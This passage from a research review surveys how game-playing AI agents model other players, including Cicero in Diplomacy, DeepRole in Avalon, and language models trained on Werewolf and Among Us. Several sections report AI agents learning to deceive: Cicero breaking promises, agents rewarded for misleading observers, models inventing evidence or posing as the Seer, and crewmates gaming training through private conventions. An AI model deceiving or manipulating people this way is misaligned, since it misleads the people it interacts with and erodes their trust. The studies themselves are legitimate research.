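Jacob and colleagues proposed a method called piKL, which assumes that players want a high score but also stay close to human habits. Each player $i$ has a policy $\pi_i$, and the method assumes that the player maximizes

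$$U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

Here $u_i$ is the player's expected score when the others play $\pi_{-i}$. The anchor policy $\tau_i$ comes from a network that imitates human games. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as the player chooses orders that the anchor considers unlikely. The number $\lambda$ sets the price of departing from human habits. If $Q_i(a)$ is the expected score from a set of orders $a$, the best policy is

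$$\pi_i(a) \propto \tau_i(a)\, e^{Q_i(a)/\lambda}$$

The program repeats this calculation for all players, since each player's expected score depends on what the others do.

With $\lambda = 0.1$, piKL predicted human orders as well as the imitation network did, and scored 1.4 times as much when it played against six copies of that network. With $\lambda = 0.001$, it predicted people better than the same search with no penalty and also scored higher, so a better model of the other players made the program stronger.

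In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) built piKL into self-play training. The resulting program, Diplodocus, treats $\lambda$ as a player's type. Its search assumes that all players' types come from a fixed range, from closely following human habits to mostly maximizing score. Diplodocus itself plays with a low $\lambda$, so it looks for strong replies to players who behave roughly like humans.

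The researchers tested four programs in a 200-game tournament, with one program and six people in each game. The 62 human participants knew that one player was a program, but not which one. Each program played 50 games, and the ranking covers the 43 participants who played at least five.

| Program | How it learned | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play anchored to human play | 27% | 1 |
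| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with some players less strongly anchored | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Best response to the imitation network | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play only | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors are 3 to 4 percentage points, so the order at the top is uncertain. DORA's low rank is much clearer.

BRBot assumed that everyone else plays exactly like the imitation network. In a separate test against a pool of other programs, it scored 18%, while the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that BRBot had learned to exploit serious blunders that the imitation network makes but people rarely do. Poker programs that rely fully on an inaccurate model of an opponent have the same problem, and piKL avoids it by relying only partly on the human data.

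Another program in the pool started from networks trained on human data, but it drifted away from human play during unrestricted self-play. It scored 15%, only slightly more than DORA's 13%.

Diplodocus uses "types" to allow for different kinds of people, but it does not estimate $\lambda$ for the particular person it is facing. It uses the same range of $\lambda$ for every player, whatever that player has done so far.

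### How Cicero uses conversation

Players reveal much more about their intentions when they can talk. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, introduced Cicero, a program for the full game. They trained it on 125,261 games from the website webDiplomacy.net, about 40,000 of which included messages. During each negotiation period, Cicero works through these steps and repeats them as messages come in:

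1. *Predict orders from the board and the conversation.* A language model trained on human games reads the position, recent orders and Cicero's own conversations. It estimates how likely each player is to choose various orders, and this estimate serves as the anchor policy $\tau$.
2. *Correct the predictions for self-interest.* Cicero runs piKL separately for itself and each other player. The anchor for each pair depends only on the conversation those two have had, because France can't react to something that Cicero told Austria in private.
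3. *Choose its own orders.* Cicero combines the six predictions and picks the orders with the highest expected score, minus a small penalty for orders that don't fit its conversations.
4. *Choose an intent.* An intent is a set of planned orders for Cicero and the player it is writing to. Cicero's part is what it currently plans to do. For the recipient, it considers orders that the recipient seems fairly likely to play and that people would discuss in this situation, and picks the one that helps Cicero most.
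5. *Write a message.* A language model with 2.7 billion parameters turns the intent into text. If Cicero plans to enter Bulgaria with the recipient's help, for example, it might ask for support there.
6. *Filter the message.* Cicero discards messages that look nonsensical, contradict its plan or would hurt its position.

Cicero has no separate lie detector, so it handles promises in step 2. Suppose England has promised to withdraw a fleet, the language model gives a 90% chance that it will and a 10% chance that it will attack, and attacking would raise England's expected score by 3 percentage points, or 0.03. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the formula raises the chance of an attack only to 11%. With $\lambda = 0.03$ it becomes 23%, and with $\lambda = 0.001$ it is almost certain. Cicero uses six values between 0.001 and 0.3, and averaging over them gives about 53%. So Cicero trusts a promise less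 the more the other player would gain by breaking it.

In one position that Bakhtin and colleagues describe, Cicero plays France and has offered England a truce. If England agrees, Cicero predicts with 85% probability that England will withdraw, and moves its fleet away. If England responds with hostility, Cicero predicts an attack with about 90% probability and defends. If England agrees but asks Cicero to leave two of its own regions undefended, Cicero moves its fleet away but keeps its armies in place.

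The language model alone would be easy to fool. In an example from the supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the model predicts with 94% probability that England will send an army to Norway. Russia then thanks England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, although England never agreed, and the model now predicts Belgium with 85% probability. In human games, such thanks usually follow a real agreement, and the model learned this correlation without learning that the agreement causes the thanks. The planning step corrects the error by checking whether the orders would benefit England.

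Cicero's filter for harmful messages comes closest to reasoning about another player's beliefs. Cicero predicts how the recipient would act after reading a message, assuming that the recipient doesn't know Cicero's plan. In sensitive situations, it discards the three worst of eight candidate messages. But Cicero only predicts what the recipient will probably do, without recording what the recipient believes.

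The table separates what the designers built in from what the networks learned.

| Part of Cicero | Built in by the designers | Learned from data or self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting orders | The piKL formula, the range of $\lambda$, a separate calculation for each pair | Which orders follow from which positions and messages, from human games |
| Planning | The search procedure | The value of positions, from self-play anchored to human play |
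| Intents | Their definition and the rules for choosing them | Which orders people talk about, from human games |
| Messages | The link between intent and text | How people phrase proposals, from human games |
| Filters | What to check and how strictly | How human messages differ from corrupted ones |

### Did Cicero win by persuasion?

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who didn't know that one player was a program. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it finished in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

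To test whether talk helped Cicero coordinate, the researchers counted attacks in which Cicero or another player supported the other's move and that move was actually made. Cicero averaged 2.6 per game, and human players in the same games averaged 3.5. The orders Cicero would have given before any talk in each turn matched 2.1 times, and those of Diplodocus, which ignores messages, 1.6 times. This comparison somewhat favors Cicero's final orders, because its allies had already adapted to what it told them.

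The supplement also tests how much Cicero gains by reading messages. Against six programs that imitate people, a silent version of Cicero averaged 13.7% when it read the messages it received and 10.8% when it ignored them. The difference is less than two standard errors, so it is only weak evidence that understanding messages raised Cicero's score. The full Cicero scored 32.0% in this test, and a version that sent about four times as many messages scored 50.4%. However, the imitators had learned that friendly players talk a lot, so they were friendly to any talkative player. Against six copies of Cicero, the talkative version scored only 15.7%, close to an equal share.

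*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) separated the effect of messages from the effect of tactics more directly. In 180 games among copies of Cicero, three of the seven players could send messages and the other four could not. Players who sent only messages about specific orders ended with 0.2 more supply centers than players who sent random old messages, with an uncertainty range from −0.5 to 0.9. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centers.

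Cicero then played 24 games against people who knew that programs were taking part, and won 20. Before each negotiation, the players entered the orders they planned to give. The researchers counted persuasion as successful if a player was sent a suggestion for a different order and then used it. People and Cicero each tried to persuade others in about 8% of their messages.

| Who tries to persuade | Success with people | Success with Cicero |
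|---|---|---|
| People | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

A program extracted the suggestions from the messages and missed about a quarter of the cases of persuasion. Still, people changed their plans at another person's suggestion about twice as often as at Cicero's. Cicero's tactics therefore account for more of its success than its ability to influence others. Attempts to persuade Cicero had low success rates, which is consistent with a planner that changes course only when a suggestion serves its own interests.

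### Did Cicero deceive people?

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as largely honest and helpful to the players it talks to. Cicero bases its messages on the orders it plans to give when it writes them, and the researchers filtered part of the training data to remove the 5% of examples in which players seemed most likely to have lied. But Cicero can change its plan after making a promise, and one of its filters withholds messages that would reveal an attack to the victim.

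In the games of Wongkamjan and colleagues, people marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. Their suspicions are poor evidence of dishonesty, though, because they identified only five of the 45 deliberate lies that people told one another in those games.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also checked automatically whether players gave the orders they had promised. Cicero broke a commitment to a person in 0.76% of its messages. People did so in 1.2% of their messages to Cicero and 1.5% of their messages to one another. Only about half of the detected cases were real, so the exact rates are unreliable.

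Simple mistakes could explain many of Cicero's broken promises. In five games with an early version, 20 of 1,013 messages contradicted its plan, and the filter caught 65% of such cases. That would leave contradictions in about 0.7% of messages, though this figure is only roughly comparable to the rate of broken promises.

The disagreement partly depends on the definition of deception. If deception means saying something one believes is false, Cicero's design mostly prevents it. Wongkamjan and colleagues also count changing plans without telling an ally, because the ally then acts on a false belief. By that standard, Cicero deceives, but less often than people do.

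People also formed a model of Cicero. They told it 273 deliberate lies in about 5,150 messages (5%), compared with 2% in their messages to one another. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players expected Cicero not to hold grudges. A related weakness is that Cicero considers only the current turn when it plans its messages, so it doesn't account for how a broken promise might damage a relationship later.

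### General language models as players

More recent programs use language models not trained specifically to negotiate in Diplomacy. Of the models tested in *SPIN-Bench* (2025), only o1-preview, o1 and GPT-4o could finish even a minimal version of the game. Later that year, in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues improved the written description of the board until a model with 24 billion parameters could reliably complete full games with negotiation, without special training. The larger models played best.

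*DipLLM* (2025) instead trains a small model, Llama 3 8B, to play Diplomacy without communication between players. Each training example contains the position, the orders already chosen for some of a player's units, an order for the next unit and an estimate of that order's value. The model therefore chooses orders one unit at a time, without having to compare every possible combination.

Finishing or winning games doesn't show that a model predicts other players' intentions, since Cicero won mainly through tactics. A more direct test would be to have a language model write down the orders it expects from each player before every turn, then compare them with the actual orders. Jacob and colleagues measured DORA's predictions of people in a similar way. Running the test with and without access to the messages would show how much they improve the model's predictions.

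### Competition, design or human data

DORA comes closest to testing whether competition alone leads agents to model other players. Its designers built in the step of predicting everyone's orders, so self-play determined only what those predictions were. The predictions worked when DORA played copies of itself but failed with people and even with a separately trained DORA. The evidence consists of scores and predicted moves, so it doesn't show whether DORA's networks represent other players' plans beyond those predictions.

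Cicero learned to infer intentions from messages by predicting the orders in human games. The people in those games were competing, but the network that learned from them received no reward for winning. Self-play did make Cicero stronger. Against the six imitators, it scored 32.0% with position estimates learned by self-play and 25.8% with estimates from human games alone. But the networks trained by self-play were never given messages, so competition can't have taught them to read intentions from what players say.

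## Inferring hidden roles in social deduction games

In Diplomacy, everybody knows which country each player commands, and only the plans are secret. In a social deduction game, the teams are secret too. A few traitors know who is on which side, but the loyal majority doesn't. Loyal players share a reward with teammates they can't identify and compete with enemies who pretend to be teammates.

### Teammates of unknown identity

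Researchers have mostly used three games:

- In *Avalon*, five players include two traitors. In each round, a player proposes a team of two or three for a mission, and everyone votes on the proposal openly. The team members then secretly choose success or sabotage. Loyal players must choose success, and a single sabotage makes the mission fail. Three successful missions win the game for the loyal side, and three failures win it for the traitors. One loyal player, Merlin, knows who the traitors are. If the loyal side wins, a traitor called the Assassin guesses who Merlin is, and a correct guess gives the traitors the victory.
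- In *Werewolf*, also known as Mafia, the werewolves secretly kill a player each night. By day, the survivors talk and vote one player out. On the villagers' side, the Seer can check one player's role each night.
- In *Among Us*, crewmates do tasks around a map while an imposter kills them one by one. When a player reports a body, the survivors talk and vote.

Knowing the other players' roles is very useful in social deduction games. In Avalon, a loyal player who proposes a team of herself and one other player chosen at random picks a traitor half the time. If she knew the roles, she would never pick one. The roles change from game to game, like the cards in poker, so an agent has to infer them as it plays.

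### How one failed mission changes the odds

Suppose an onlooker watches five people play Avalon, two of whom are traitors. There are ten possible pairs of traitors, each with a probability of 10%. Each player belongs to four of these pairs and is therefore a traitor with probability 40%. Players 1 and 2 go on the first mission, and one sabotage card turns up.

The card rules out the three pairs that contain neither player 1 nor player 2, which leaves seven. Their probabilities depend on how often traitors sabotage missions. Suppose each traitor on a mission independently sabotages it with probability $s$. If exactly one of the two players is a traitor, the chance of seeing one sabotage card is $s$. If both are traitors, it is $2s(1-s)$, because one must sabotage while the other holds back. All pairs were equally likely beforehand, so by Bayes' rule each pair's new probability is proportional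 to this chance.

| Player | Chance of being a traitor before the mission | Afterwards, if $s$ = 50% | Afterwards, if $s$ = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 40% | 57% | 53% |
| 3, 4 or 5 | 40% | 29% | 31% |

If $s$ is 50%, the seven pairs are equally likely. If $s$ is 80%, the chance that players 1 and 2 are both traitors falls to 6%, because two traitors would then usually have played two sabotage cards.

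The players know more than the onlooker because each knows their own role. If player 1 is loyal, she knows that player 2 sabotaged the mission. If player 3 is loyal, he can rule out the pairs that include him. With $s$ = 50%, he then gives players 1 and 2 a 60% chance each of being traitors, and players 4 and 5 a 40% chance each. Suppose he also remembers that player 4 voted for this team. If traitors approve 90% of the teams that include their partner, and players otherwise approve half of all teams, this vote raises his suspicion of player 4 from 40% to 55%.

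A player can rule out impossible pairs of traitors using only the rules of the game, but judging how likely the remaining pairs are requires a model of how traitors vote and sabotage. A traitor who understands that model can vote in ways that mislead players who rely on it.

### DeepRole calculates its beliefs

Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games*, built this calculation into DeepRole, a program for five-player Avalon. It tracks complete role assignments. There are 60 of them, since each of the ten pairs of traitors allows two choices of Assassin and three of Merlin. If $\rho$ is an assignment and $h$ the public history of the game, DeepRole's belief is

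$$b(\rho \mid h) \propto b(\rho)\; c(\rho, h) \prod_i \pi_i(h, \rho)$$

Here $b(\rho)$ is the starting probability of 1/60, and $\pi_i(h,\rho)$ is the probability that player $i$ would have acted as the history requires, given what that player would know under $\rho$. The factor $c(\rho,h)$ is 0 if the assignment contradicts the history and 1 otherwise. DeepRole needs this factor because it calculates each player's probability separately. For example, if $\rho$ makes both members of a failed two-player mission loyal, each member's choice of success is plausible on its own, but the mission could not have failed.

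DeepRole chooses its moves by regret minimization, the method behind most strong poker programs. It looks a limited distance ahead, then uses neural networks to estimate the loyal side's chance of winning under each of the 60 role assignments. It learned without data from human games, and it forms its beliefs by assuming that everyone plays as it would. Of two otherwise identical versions, the one without the factor $c$ was weaker. DeepRole also did better than LogicBot, a scripted player that keeps a list of the assignments still possible and picks among them at random.

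Serrino and colleagues then let DeepRole play with people on ProAvalon.com. The people could chat, but DeepRole neither wrote nor read messages. The table shows how often the fifth player's side won, depending on who the fifth player was.

| Fifth player | With four copies of DeepRole | With four people |
|---|---|---|
| DeepRole, loyal | 34.4% | 51.4% |
| A person, loyal | 25.6% | 40.3% |
| DeepRole, traitor | 65.6% | 67.4% |
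| A person, traitor | 57.8% | 59.7% |

DeepRole was better than people at both finding traitors and being one. It played only 80 games with four people, so the evidence from those games for each role separately is weak. Over both roles together, its side won 60.0% of those games, compared with 48.1% when the fifth player was human.

The researchers could read DeepRole's beliefs directly. When it was loyal and played with four people, its belief in the true pair of traitors rose quickly in games where three missions succeeded. In games where three missions failed, it had often not identified the traitors. Its belief in the true pair also rose when it only observed games among five people. The inference therefore works on players who differ from DeepRole, but it comes entirely from the system's design.

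*Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025) adds conversation to this approach. A language model interprets what players say, and a separate probabilistic model tracks who is probably a traitor.

### Rewarding agents for misleading others

Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, rewarded agents for changing other agents' beliefs and left them to learn how. In their game, Rescue the General, four blue soldiers try to drag a general to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. One red soldier tries to find the general and shoot him. One green soldier only wants to harvest trees. The red soldier can see everyone's team, while the others see only their own. The agents can't talk.

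Red's bonus depends on how its action looks to another soldier:

$$\text{bonus} = -\log \frac{\pi_{\text{red}}(a)}{\sum_z \pi_z(a)\, P(z)}$$

In this formula, $\pi_z(a)$ is the probability the observer assigns to a soldier of team $z$ taking action $a$ in red's situation, and $P(z)$ is the observer's current belief that red belongs to team $z$. Red has to estimate both. Suppose the observer thinks there is a 20% chance that red is on the red team, 60% blue and 20% green. Red fires a shot that a red soldier would fire 40% of the time and blue and green soldiers would each fire 10% of the time. The fraction is 0.4/0.16 = 2.5, so the observer's suspicion rises to 50% and red loses 0.92 points. If red instead harvests a tree, which a green soldier would do 50% of the time and red and blue soldiers would each do 10% of the time, suspicion falls to 11% and red gains 0.59 points.

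The calculation has recursion depth 2 because red has to estimate what blue believes about red's knowledge. Shooting toward the general gives red away only if blue knows that red can see the general.

Aitchison and colleagues trained four runs with the bonus and four without it. At the end, blue soldiers gave a player's true role an average probability of 0.617 with the bonus and 0.707 without it. Guessing from the number of players on each team would give 0.659. Deceptive red soldiers thus seem to have left blue worse informed than if it had seen nothing, but the margin of error for the 0.617 is 0.08. Red's average score improved from −8.71 to −7.21 with the bonus, but red still lost most of the time, since a loss counts −10 and a win 10.

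Without the bonus, red did not learn to deceive, even though it was competing and hiding its role seemed useful, but the green soldiers did start to act deceptively. The researchers suspect that red was imitating green, so green had to avoid looking like green to escape blue's attacks.

These role predictions come from a separate network that the researchers discarded after training. The network that chose the soldiers' moves had its own weights, so the figures show how much an observer could infer, but not whether blue used any such inference in its play.

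### Hidden Agenda and plain reinforcement learning

*Hidden Agenda* (Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán et al., 2022) tested how well agents do with less help. Four crewmates collect fuel cells and deliver them to a central room, while one impostor tries to freeze them with a short-range beam. Periodically, all the players move to a voting room, where for 25 steps they can see one another's votes and change their own, but can't talk. Each player on the winning side gets 4 points and each player on the losing side loses 4, with small additional rewards for actions such as picking up fuel.

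In ten training runs with a standard reinforcement learning method, the outcome was always the same. The impostor won, mostly by freezing the crewmates. Kopparapu and colleagues then changed the training in two ways. They told the part of the network that estimates future rewards who the impostor was, and they trained the agent's memory to predict the other players' roles. During play, the agents received none of this information. Ten runs with these changes ended in three different patterns:

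- In five runs, the impostor won by freezing crewmates.
- In three, the crewmates won by voting the impostor out.
- In two, the crewmates won mainly by delivering fuel.

Kopparapu and colleagues call these patterns equilibria, meaning that learning settled on them, but did not check whether they are Nash equilibria. In the runs where crewmates came to dominate, their role predictions had improved early in training. Role inference, which competition alone did not produce, therefore seems to have helped them, though the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the better reward estimates.

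The crewmates may also have learned something narrower than role inference. The same agent played the impostor in every game, and only the players' colors changed, so crewmates could have learned to recognize how that agent moved. In the runs won by delivering fuel, the crewmates worked in pairs, and partners usually voted alike. Partners see the same events, which could explain this, but copying a partner's vote would produce the same pattern.

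### Language models that play Werewolf

Language models already contain a lot of knowledge about lying and suspicion, so they have less to learn from further training. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*, studied a seven-player game with two werewolves. Their agent prompts a language model to separate facts from claims, guess each player's role and rate each player's reliability from 1 to 10. The model then proposes several different actions, and a small network trained by reinforcement learning picks one.

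The small network corrects biases in the language model's choices. On the first night, for example, the werewolves know nothing about the other players and should kill at random. The language model alone preferred player 0, while the trained network chose almost evenly. The full agent won 30% of its games as a villager and 70% as a werewolf. Without the network and the variety of proposals, it won 22% and 61%. Without the prompted role guesses as well, it won 16% and 54%. So role inference helped on both sides, but it came from the prompt, since reinforcement learning never changed the language model. In games with six people, the agent won 36% as a villager and 67% as a werewolf, about as often as a human player in its place (38% and 66%).

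In *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Llama 3 8B. Their method sorts the model's statements into groups such as "claims to be the Seer", uses regret minimization to find which groups lead to wins, and trains the model to prefer statements from those groups. They repeated this cycle three times. Against a fixed opponent, the villagers' accuracy at identifying werewolves rose from 59% to 72% between the first and third cycles, and their win rate rose from 18% to 27%.

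The training rewarded useful statements but not correct guesses about roles, so better inference appeared as a by-product. But the trained Seer also learned to accuse the werewolves it had found and to ask all the villagers to vote together. Clearer statements from the Seer improve every villager's guesses, even if no villager has become better at reading behavior.

### Rewarding correct guesses about roles

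Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested directly whether the reward for winning is enough. They used a text version of Among Us with four crewmates and one imposter, and a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They compared ordinary reinforcement learning with two additional training signals:

- *Listening.* Before and during each discussion, the game asks every living crewmate whom it would vote for now. Training raises the probability that the crewmate names the true imposter.
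- *Speaking.* After each message, the speaker receives a reward equal to the change in the living crewmates' total probability for the true imposter. If three crewmates give the imposter probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 before a message and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 after it, the speaker earns 0.6.

Reinforcement learning alone improved the win rate, but the crewmates did not learn to identify the imposter. Even a model that had already learned to do so quickly lost the ability and came to vote for all players with equal probability. Crewmates can win by finishing their tasks, and one correct vote rarely decides a game, so the reward for winning barely favored good votes. Adding both additional signals doubled the win rate compared with reinforcement learning alone, and most of that gain came from the listening signal. Crewmates also won 51–56% of games against imposters that had trained to beat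 them.

The speaking reward doesn't require the speaker to represent anyone's beliefs. The training program measures the change in beliefs, and the model only has to learn which kinds of message tend to cause it. For example, it learned to invent evidence against the true imposter.

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, found the same problem with newer models and more games. Training on wins alone gave unstable results across six games. In Avalon, the model's side won 23% of games at the start of training and 39% at the end, but averaged only 25% along the way. When the researchers instead rewarded one model, Qwen2.5-7B, for inferring roles from game transcripts, its accuracy in Avalon rose from 55% to 78%. Calling everybody loyal would score 60% in a five-player game, so the gain over guessing is smaller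 than it looks. But the trained model was more accurate about the second mission (85%) than the first (71%), which suggests that it was using evidence as it accumulated.

Training on wins alone was enough in one exceptional case. Zhang and colleagues trained four models this way, each in a fixed Avalon role. The Assassin made steady progress, but the ordinary loyal player, the ordinary traitor and Merlin did not. The Assassin can win the game with a single correct guess about Merlin, so its reward depends heavily on one inference. It also learned to say very little during the game. Competition can therefore teach role inference if the inference decides the outcome often enough to influence training.

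The researchers next trained a model to control all the good players in nine-player Werewolf. They rewarded it for correct role guesses, for votes that followed its suggestions and for events such as voting out a werewolf, but not for winning. Its win rate rose from about 10% to at least 95%. The model then played 100 games against each of nine language models, which controlled the werewolves. Most of the nine were stronger general models than it was. Its win rate ranged from 72% against Kimi-K2.5 to 96% against Qwen3-4B.

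### Gains in finding enemies and gains in hiding

The loyal side's win rate mostly reflects how well its agents find enemies, while the traitors' win rate reflects how well they hide. The side that knows the roles usually wins more often. *CaM-Wolf* (2026) reports this for Werewolf with every language model and prompting method tested, and attributes the size of the gap in win rates to the models' weakness at reasoning from incomplete information.

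Training has often helped the hiding side at least as much as the other side. In the three cycles by Xu, Gu and colleagues, the werewolves' win rate rose by 19 points and the villagers' by 9. Part of the werewolves' gain came from getting better at spotting the Seer (61% to 73%) and the Doctor (49% to 67%), who can save a victim. The rest came from hiding their own role. Early in training, some werewolves accidentally revealed it, but later they posed as the Seer and reported made-up findings.

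Measuring what other players believe or do separates inferring roles from hiding them more cleanly than win rates do. In Rescue the General, the drop in the accuracy of blue's role predictions measures hiding. Zhang and colleagues measured it through votes in a short version of Werewolf, where a model played the Minion, who helps the werewolf without being one. The Minion learned to steer other players' votes away from the werewolf, raising the share of votes that missed the werewolf by between 3.3% and 36.5%, depending on the model. The models learned to infer roles more consistently than they learned to influence votes.

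Language models can also hide their roles without training on these games. *Hoodwinked* (O'Gara, 2023) found that more advanced models were the more effective killers in 18 of 24 comparisons, mainly because they were more persuasive in discussion. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) analyzed 1,100 games of Among Us between language models. The imposters mostly gave evasive answers rather than lying outright, and their deception rarely helped them win.

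### Winning without reading minds

An agent can win these games without representing what anybody believes. It may instead rely on conventions among copies of itself, suspicious-sounding language or simple voting rules.

Sarkar and colleagues saw a convention of this kind when they trained all the crewmates at once. The crewmates sometimes learned to stay silent in discussions. Only the imposter spoke, so the crewmates voted for the speaker and won nearly every game. In other runs, they all waited in the starting room and voted out whoever left. The researchers prevented this by keeping one crewmate's policy fixed, so the others couldn't settle on a private signal. DeepRole also couldn't rely on private conventions in its games with people, because they had never trained with it.

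The Werewolf results of Zhang and colleagues don't rule out a simpler explanation. All the good players were copies of one model, and the werewolves were always a different model, so the copies could have learned to recognize their own writing style and suspect anyone who wrote differently. This would work against unfamiliar models too. A stricter test would include good players from another model, or let the trained model play some of the werewolves. Raters who judged complete games without knowing which model had played did give the trained model higher marks for reading others (2.25 against 1.35 out of 5). However, one of the checks treats a language model, Qwen3.7-Plus, as an evaluator, so some of these ratings may not come from people.

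The agents in DeepRole, Rescue the General and Hidden Agenda don't use language, so speech cues can't explain their results. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) tests whether language models rely on such cues. In ordinary Werewolf, a model can do well by voting for whoever sounds suspicious. Mittal added a Jester, who wins by being voted out, so a suspicious player may want the votes. In 60 games with three models from 2024 and 2025, the Jester won 60–70% of the time. When GPT-4.1 played the werewolves, they helped vote out the Jester on the first day in 60–70% of games, which made it win. These models responded to suspicious behavior without considering what the player stood to gain. Only DeepSeek-V3.1, playing the Jester, learned to look suspicious without seeming to do it on purpose.

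An agent with accurate beliefs may not act on them. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave language models in nine-player Werewolf an external record of how likely each player was to hold each role. The good side's win rate rose from 20.5% to 39.0% over 200 matched pairs of games, but the models' actions matched the record's recommendations only about 21% of the time. Giving the record to the werewolves alone helped the good side more than giving it to the good side alone. Gao and colleagues therefore leave the cause of the improvement open.

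None of these experiments shows that an agent learned, from the reward for winning, to represent what others believe about it. Aitchison and colleagues built that representation into the bonus, and DeepRole's beliefs follow from its equations. The Merlin role offers a way to test for this ability. Merlin has to use secret knowledge without letting the Assassin notice, but a trained agent could do this with a fixed rule, such as approving a bad team now and then. To distinguish the two, researchers could vary what the Assassin is likely to believe. If another loyal player has voted correctly in every round, the Assassin probably suspects that player of being Merlin. A Merlin that tracks the Assassin's beliefs can then vote more openly, while one that follows a fixed rule will vote as before.

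## Language models trained in competitive language games

The studies of social deduction trained language models to win one kind of game and mostly tested them on that game. Other researchers train a model on a few simple games and test whether it improves at tasks it never practiced. If competition teaches a model to reason about other minds in general, the model should also do better against new opponents and on questions about what people believe. But most of these tests measure mathematics and general knowledge.

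### How a language model plays against itself

In a language game, a program describes the position to the model in words, for example by listing the player's card and the bets so far. The model writes its reasoning and ends with a move in a fixed format. The program carries out the move and describes the new position to the other player, which is the same model with different instructions about its role. At the end, the winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser −1. Training then updates this shared model to make the text from the winner's turns more likely and the text from the loser's turns less likely.

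Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, write the update after a game as

$$\Delta\theta \propto \sum_{p} A_p \sum_{t \in T_p} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t, p), \qquad A_p = R_p - b_p$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $T_p$ for the turns of player $p$, $s_t$ for the position at turn $t$, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t, p)$ for the probability that the model writes the text $y_t$. $R_p$ is the player's reward, and $b_p$ is a running average of the rewards in that role.

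Many games favor one side, so the training method subtracts each side's average reward. If a win earns 1 and a loss earns −1, and the first player in tic-tac-toe wins 60% of games and loses the rest, the average reward is 0.2 for the first player and −0.2 for the second. A win then counts 0.8 for the first player and 1.2 for the second. When Liu and colleagues left out this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing.

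Like other self-play agents, the model has to infer the opponent's card in Kuhn poker but gains little from working out what kind of player it faces.

### What SPIRAL and MARSHAL tested

SPIRAL uses only competitive games. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, added a small version of the cooperative card game Hanabi.

| | Liu and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters | Qwen3-4B |
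| Training games | Tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker, a negotiation game | Tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker, small Hanabi |
| Other player | The model's current copy | The model's current copy, as a partner in Hanabi |
| New games in the tests | Snake, Pig Dice, Truth and Deception | Connect Four, Leduc hold'em, a larger Hanabi |
| Other tests | Eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge | Seven such benchmarks, with the model alone and in groups |
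| Theory-of-mind benchmark | None | None |

SPIRAL raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on the eight benchmarks from 34.0% to 44.5%, although the training contained no benchmark problems. A copy trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model reached 39.7%, so exposure to the games alone does not explain the whole gain.

The three base models, which had learned only to continue text, gained about 8 to 10 points. A model already trained to follow instructions gained 2.0 points, and one already trained to reason gained 1.4. Part of the base models' gain may therefore come from learning to reason at length and answer in the required form, which ordinary instruction training also teaches. The pattern was the same in games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model. The base model won 18.7% of games on average and the SPIRAL model 59.5%, but an instruction-tuned model without game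 training won 57.6%.

Of the new games, Liu and colleagues chose Truth and Deception to test strategic skill. The base model won 49.6% of these games against Gemini 2.0 Flash. It won 82.8% after training on the negotiation game alone and 79.9% after training on tic-tac-toe alone. Tic-tac-toe has no hidden information and no conversation, so most of this improvement can't come from practice at inferring what another player knows or wants.

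Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 sort the model's written reasoning into types. An example of one type, "pattern recognition", comes from a poker game in which the opponent had won the previous rounds holding the king. The model concludes that this player "likely has strong cards or bluffs consistently". The first half of that conclusion is a mistake, because earlier cards carry no information about a new deal, even though the reasoning looks like opponent modeling.

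### Fixed opponents and cooperative games

Liu and colleagues also trained models against opponents that never learn, to test whether a changing opponent matters. Performance collapsed when the opponent moved at random. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the model won no games early in training and 62.5% near the end, but its benchmark scores stopped improving. In self-play, the model kept winning about half its games against earlier versions of itself, and its benchmark scores continued to rise.

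Yuan and colleagues ran a similar control with strong fixed opponents. The model trained on tic-tac-toe improved its score in that game from 75 to 88 when it moved first, but its scores fell from 31 to 20 in Connect Four and from 50 to 35 in small Hanabi. The model trained on poker scored zero in all five other games, which suggests that it no longer produced usable moves.

These controls show that self-play teaches broader skills than training against a fixed opponent, but not that it teaches opponent modeling, because neither condition requires the model to tell opponents apart. Training that required this would need a pool of varied, unlabeled opponents.

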